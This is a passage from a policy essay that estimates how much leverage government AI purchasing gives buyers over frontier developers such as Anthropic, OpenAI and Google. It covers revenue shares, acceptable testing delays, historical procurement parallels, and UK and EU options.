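The half billion dollars forecast to come from public customers is about 1 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, which will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. This share is a rough estimate because the forecast is from March, before most of the year's growth. The same amount would be 2.6 percent of revenue at the first quarter's pace of $19 billion a year, and 0.6 percent at October's pace, which Sacra estimates at $80 billion a year.

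A single large business customer can be worth more to a developer than the entire public sector. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months, an average of $1.7 billion each. That average is more than three times what the company expected from the public sector in a year.

Much less is known about the other developers.

| Developer | Latest revenue | Disclosed public sales | Unknown |
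|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion in the third quarter | Over $0.5 billion a year, forecast in March | Actual sales since the ban |
| OpenAI | $10 billion in the third quarter | Pentagon agreement of 2025, worth up to $200 million | Amount spent, other agencies, sales through Microsoft |
| Google | About $400 billion for its parent company in 2025 | $0.47 per agency for Gemini | Agencies' cloud and AI use beyond that offer |

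OpenAI's revenue rose to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. By the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would be 0.4 percent of OpenAI's current annualized revenue. Google is so large that even substantial government AI sales could make little difference to it.

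### What a buyer can demand for 47 cents

Under OneGov, the General Services Administration's (GSA) programme of government-wide software deals, Google charges each agency $0.47 for a year of Gemini for Government. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that in November the company extended the offer to 28 February 2027. If 400 agencies signed up, Google would collect $188.

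GSA says OneGov has saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 each. GSA presumably measures savings against list prices, so the $1.4 billion roughly indicates what the tools would have cost without the discounts. Even $1.4 billion a year would be only about 1 percent of what Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn.

An agency can't put much pressure on Google by withholding part of a 47-cent price, since 15 percent of it is 7 cents. Google probably made the offer in the hope that federal employees would get used to Gemini and that their agencies would later pay for it. The agency's leverage therefore comes from those later sales.

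A buyer paying almost nothing can reasonably ask for things that cost the vendor little, such as the results of tests it has already run, notice of changes and access for government testers. A new million-dollar audit is harder to get. GSA could still ask for one by announcing, when a promotional deal begins, that only vendors with an audit report may compete for the paid contract that follows. It would have to do this before staff come to rely on the cheap tools. Wilkinson reports that agencies are already dealing with their dependence on promotional prices.

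Other vendors have moved to charging by usage. OpenAI did so in a deal that runs through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*), and Anthropic followed in October after an offer of $1 per user. Under these deals, if a vendor withholds test results, an agency can move some of its work to a rival, and the vendor immediately loses revenue. This threat is smaller than cancelling a contract but more credible. However, agencies may find their bills hard to predict, as the analyst firm Gartner warns, and may choose the cheapest model over the best-tested one.

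### When would a developer walk away?

The first inequality in the opening section compares the developer's profit from a sale with the cost of complying. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of that profit.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing, which left about 40 percent of revenue before salaries and other costs. If public sales earn the same margin, $500 million in annual revenue would leave about $200 million. Leaving aside what a public buyer's approval is worth elsewhere, Anthropic should accept terms that cost it less than $200 million a year.

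Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most intensive audit costs far less. The price should therefore not stop a developer of Anthropic's size from accepting one, though the developer may worry about exposing its secrets.

Delay is much more expensive. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, and that testing holds up its release to everyone:

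*$184 million × 10% × 40% = about $7.4 million of lost profit a day*

*$200 million ÷ $7.4 million = 27 days*

On these assumptions, Anthropic would give up its public customers rather than accept more than about four weeks of delay to major releases each year. With two major releases a year, the limit would be about two weeks each. If testing delayed only the government's own use of the model, Anthropic would lose little.

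Some safety demands would cost even more. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers weren't doing anything dangerous, but if a public buyer required Anthropic to find and remove them all, the lost profit would be several times what the buyer's contracts bring in.

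The $200 million could be too high, because Anthropic was short of computing power in the third quarter and spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity. If it lost its public customers during a shortage, it could use the same chips to serve private ones and lose much less. The figure could also be too low, because Anthropic expected its public-sector business to grow to several billion dollars a year within five years and would be giving up that prospect too.

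### Sales through cloud firms and contractors

Many agencies get a model through a cloud platform or as part of a contractor's product. If the government's terms cover these sales, the developer has more to lose. In May, the design-software company Figma said the government's dispute with Anthropic could hurt Figma's federal sales because it had built AI features on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A company in Figma's position has a strong reason to want a model the government will accept.

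The next table repeats the estimate for larger amounts of revenue, using the same 40 percent margin.

| Anthropic sales at stake | Revenue a year | Profit a year | Longest acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast public-sector sales | $500 million | $200 million | 27 days |
| Those sales plus other contractors' federal work (assumed) | $800 million | $320 million | 43 days |
| Everything at risk from the full ban (at least) | $2 billion | $800 million | 109 days |

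The $300 million added in the second row is a guess. Anthropic's forecast may already include some sales through contractors, because the company warned that its public-sector revenue could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defence contractors cut ties. The $2 billion is the low end of the loss Anthropic forecast in court. Much of that loss depended on Hegseth's unlawful order to contractors, so the loss from a lawful purchasing rule would be closer to the figure in the second row.

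Contractors are likely to pass the terms on to developers. Tillipman points out that a contractor risks a False Claims Act case if a failure further down its supply chain makes its certification false. The contractor has good reason to demand incident reports and cooperation with audits from the developer, even if the developer has no government contract. She adds that contractors often fight over terms but rarely give up federal business.

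A small contractor can't make a frontier developer provide evidence of testing, but a cloud firm might. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market, according to Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper. The federal government spent more than $92 billion on information technology in 2021, so these firms have a lot of federal business to protect. If GSA allowed only tested models in the catalogues that cloud firms offer to agencies, the firms would have to get the evidence from developers or drop their models. Google also sells its own model, Gemini, alongside Claude and could use the rule to favour Gemini. Eyre proposes requiring vendors to treat other companies' products as they treat their own, which would reduce this risk.

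### Car safety: a small buyer and a large market

A buyer with a small share of a market can still influence it if sellers find it easier to change the product for everyone than to make a separate version. In 1964 Congress required the cars that federal agencies bought to meet safety standards set by the General Services Administration (GSA). The agencies bought tens of thousands of cars a year, well under 1 percent of US sales. In 1965 GSA issued 17 standards, starting with the 1967 models, that covered features such as padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering columns and brakes with a backup circuit.

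Carmakers soon made several of these features standard on cars for the public, partly because a separate production line for so few vehicles would have been expensive. They had other reasons too. States were already passing their own rules, such as requirements for seat belts. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965, and Senate hearings kept car safety in the news. In September 1966 Congress passed a law that covered all new cars, and the first national standards drew heavily on GSA's. Government purchasing probably sped up some changes by a year or two and gave regulators a tested starting point, but it probably would not have changed the whole market alone.

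Airbags show the limits of public buyers' leverage more clearly. In the 1970s carmakers sold few of them and resisted a mandate. GSA then ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag for 1985, and Ford later offered the same airbag to private buyers. The order showed that a manufacturer could fit airbags in an ordinary, inexpensive car. But in 1984 the transport department had also ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, either airbags or self-fastening seat belts, and many chose the belts at first. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on many models in the late 1980s, as buyers became more interested in safety. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

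### Accessible software

The federal accessibility rule, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, is a closer parallel because it covers software. Congress strengthened it in 1998, and it has applied to most federal technology purchases since 2001. Vendors usually fill out a common form describing how well their product meets the standard. Tillipman credits the rule with changing the wider market.

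Her account is plausible, but she does not measure how much of the change federal purchasing caused. Vendors also faced disability lawsuits, state laws and, later, European accessibility rules. International web guidelines gave the vendors' customers a common standard, which made it cheaper to serve them all with one product.

The wider market is also still far from accessible. WebAIM, a non-profit at Utah State University, checked a million popular home pages in 2025 and found detectable accessibility failures on about 95 percent. Most of those pages belong to organisations that sell no software to the government, so the figure does not measure how well Section 508 works for vendors, but it shows that a federal purchasing rule can make a form widespread without making most of the internet accessible.

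AI test results should spread to other customers more easily than airbags did, because a developer can reuse one report with almost no extra work. Safeguards are less certain to spread because a developer can change them for one group of users. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards. If the government demanded stricter safeguards, a developer could add them only to the government's version, which a carmaker could not have done as cheaply with airbags. A buyer that relies on its demands also benefiting other customers should therefore ask mainly for evidence about the underlying model.

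Government disapproval can also deter a developer's private customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. In March, Anthropic told the court that talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions had been disrupted. A published test failure might frighten private customers in the same way, which would give a public buyer far more influence than its own spending does. That prospect would also make developers more reluctant to hand over unfavourable results.

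### Can agencies refuse?

An agency can usually refuse to buy from any one developer. In June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, less than four months after announcing its ban (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Sacra reports that companies also often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out.

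Refusing every developer is much harder. If all the leading companies rejected a testing requirement, agencies would have to use older models or go back to working without AI. A few agencies may already feel unable to refuse even one company. The health department gave Anthropic a sole-source award, meaning it did not ask rivals to bid. If the department later needed to suspend Claude, it would first have to find a replacement.

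The government's threat to buy elsewhere is most believable when at least one good developer has already agreed to its terms. CAISI's existing agreements would help if a purchasing rule required a completed CAISI evaluation, because five companies already take part. These companies could still object to a new condition, such as letting an agency read the results, but one that refused would risk losing the contract to a rival.

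Agencies could more easily refuse a vendor if they bought from two from the start and kept their prompts, records and tests in a form that works with both. Eyre recommends a similar approach to cloud services, along with a ban on fees for moving data to another provider. Maintaining two systems would add work for staff. A benefits office, for example, might send 10 percent of its routine letters through a second model to check that the model works.

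Foreign governments may keep buying a model that the US government has refused, and American officials may fear that other countries will use AI better. That fear is reasonable in defence, where a rival could gain an advantage from a model that the Pentagon had turned down. It is a weaker argument against a few weeks of testing before a tax office starts using a chatbot. The threat of losing US government sales would be small even without foreign government buyers, because private customers already provide nearly all of the developers' revenue.

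### Britain

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Few buyers besides the British government have experts who can do this. But the government does not generally require such a test before it buys a model, and the institute has no legal power to demand one.

Britain's spending would give it little extra power. The NHS in England employs about 1.5 million people. Anthropic charges businesses $20 a month for a standard seat, billed yearly, so a seat for every employee would bring in:

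*1.5 million × $20 × 12 = $360 million a year*

That is 0.45 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. At the same 40 percent margin, it would justify delaying a major release by about 20 days. The real figure would be lower, because many NHS staff would not need a seat and the NHS would expect a discount.

Britain could still get useful evidence by asking developers that already let the institute test their models to let the NHS see a summary of the results before buying. They would lose little by agreeing. But a developer may give the institute less access if an unfavourable result could lose it a contract. The institute could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which findings it would share and giving the developer time to fix a problem before reporting to buyers.

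### Europe

European governments would have more influence if they bought together. A joint contract for ten million public employees at the same list price would be worth $2.4 billion a year, about 3 percent of Anthropic's October rate, or about 130 days' delay. No such contract exists, and if one split the work among several developers, each would have less to lose.

In 2020 the European Commission began negotiating COVID-19 vaccine contracts for all 27 EU member states, which kept them from bidding against each other. But when AstraZeneca fell far behind on deliveries in early 2021, the Commission could sue the company but not quickly replace the missing doses. A seller loses more by refusing a combined order, but the buyers still need another supplier.

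European public bodies can buy AI using model contract clauses that grew out of work by the city of Amsterdam. A 2025 update has one version for high-risk systems, which covers risk management, technical documents, human oversight and audits, and a lighter version for other systems. The clauses are voluntary and mainly bind the supplier of a finished system. A supplier that builds on an American model still needs the developer's help to answer questions about it.

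European buyers have another advantage, since the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A public body could ask a vendor for evidence that the developer is complying. The contract would then support a law that applies whether or not the developer sells to governments.

An open-weight model gives a European buyer one more option, which makes a threat to refuse an American model more believable. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July. A government can run its own copy, test it for as long as it likes and decide when to update it. But it would still not know how the developer trained the model, and many officials would be reluctant to rely on a Chinese one.

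The United States might respond to new conditions with trade measures, as it did when it threatened tariffs in the dispute over what the NHS pays for medicines. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among others, over the EU's treatment of American technology firms. A developer could also release its models later in countries with demanding terms, as drug companies do with new medicines in New Zealand.

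European governments would have a better legal defence if they applied the same tests to Mistral as to American companies. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement forbids its members, including the US, the UK and the EU, from discriminating against each other's suppliers in the contracts it covers. But equal treatment might not prevent retaliation, because a government that wants to protect its AI companies can object to the cost of a test even when every vendor has to take it.

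### Contracts or legislation?

Legislation would reach developers that do not sell to governments, and it would let elected representatives debate the rules in public. These are good reasons to prefer legislation for any requirement meant to protect the whole public.

They don't rule out using contracts in the meantime. Congress passed its general car safety law two years after it set standards for government cars, so purchasing did not prevent legislation in that case. Legislation can take much longer. Eyre describes how President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination by defence contractors in 1941, but Congress did not pass a general ban on employment discrimination until 1964. Presidents also cannot be sure how far their purchasing powers extend. Courts disagreed about whether President Biden could require federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

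The estimate above suggests that a buyer has a good chance of getting an audit through a contract, because an audit costs a developer very little compared with its public sales. A requirement that causes a long delay or the loss of many customers costs much more, and a developer that accepts it alone may lose business to rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Only legislation, or an agreement that covers all the main developers, could impose such costs on everyone.

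Public buyers may also care more about their own users than about other people. A benefits office will test whether a chatbot gives claimants the right answer before it worries about cyberattacks on a foreign hospital. A government as a whole has broader interests, because it also pays for disaster relief, hospitals and defence. GSA's car standards, for instance, included a control on exhaust fumes, which protected the public as well as the cars' users. A central body such as CAISI could therefore set the tests for harm to outsiders that every agency must require, and each agency could add tests for its own work.

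The objection that governments change their aims, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, is harder to answer. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus lists a change in the government's view of the company as a risk of selling to government agencies. A multi-year contract gives some stability, but the government can agree to weaker terms or stop enforcing them. A statute is harder to reverse. Buyers could also limit their conditions to requests for evidence, which would leave officials less room to dictate what a model should refuse or which opinions it should avoid. A later administration could still add those demands, and developers would already be used to accepting conditions.

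Compliance costs also favour large companies. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic about 0.003 percent of nine months' revenue, but it would cost a company with $20 million in annual revenue 5 percent of that revenue. Eyre warns that AI contracts could further entrench the dominant firms, and a costly testing rule would make this worse. The government could apply the rule only to developers above a certain size, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for its review.

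A threshold based on size would miss small developers with dangerous models. The government could pay for their audits itself. Ten audits at $1 million each would cost $10 million, less than 1 percent of what GSA says it has saved on AI tools.
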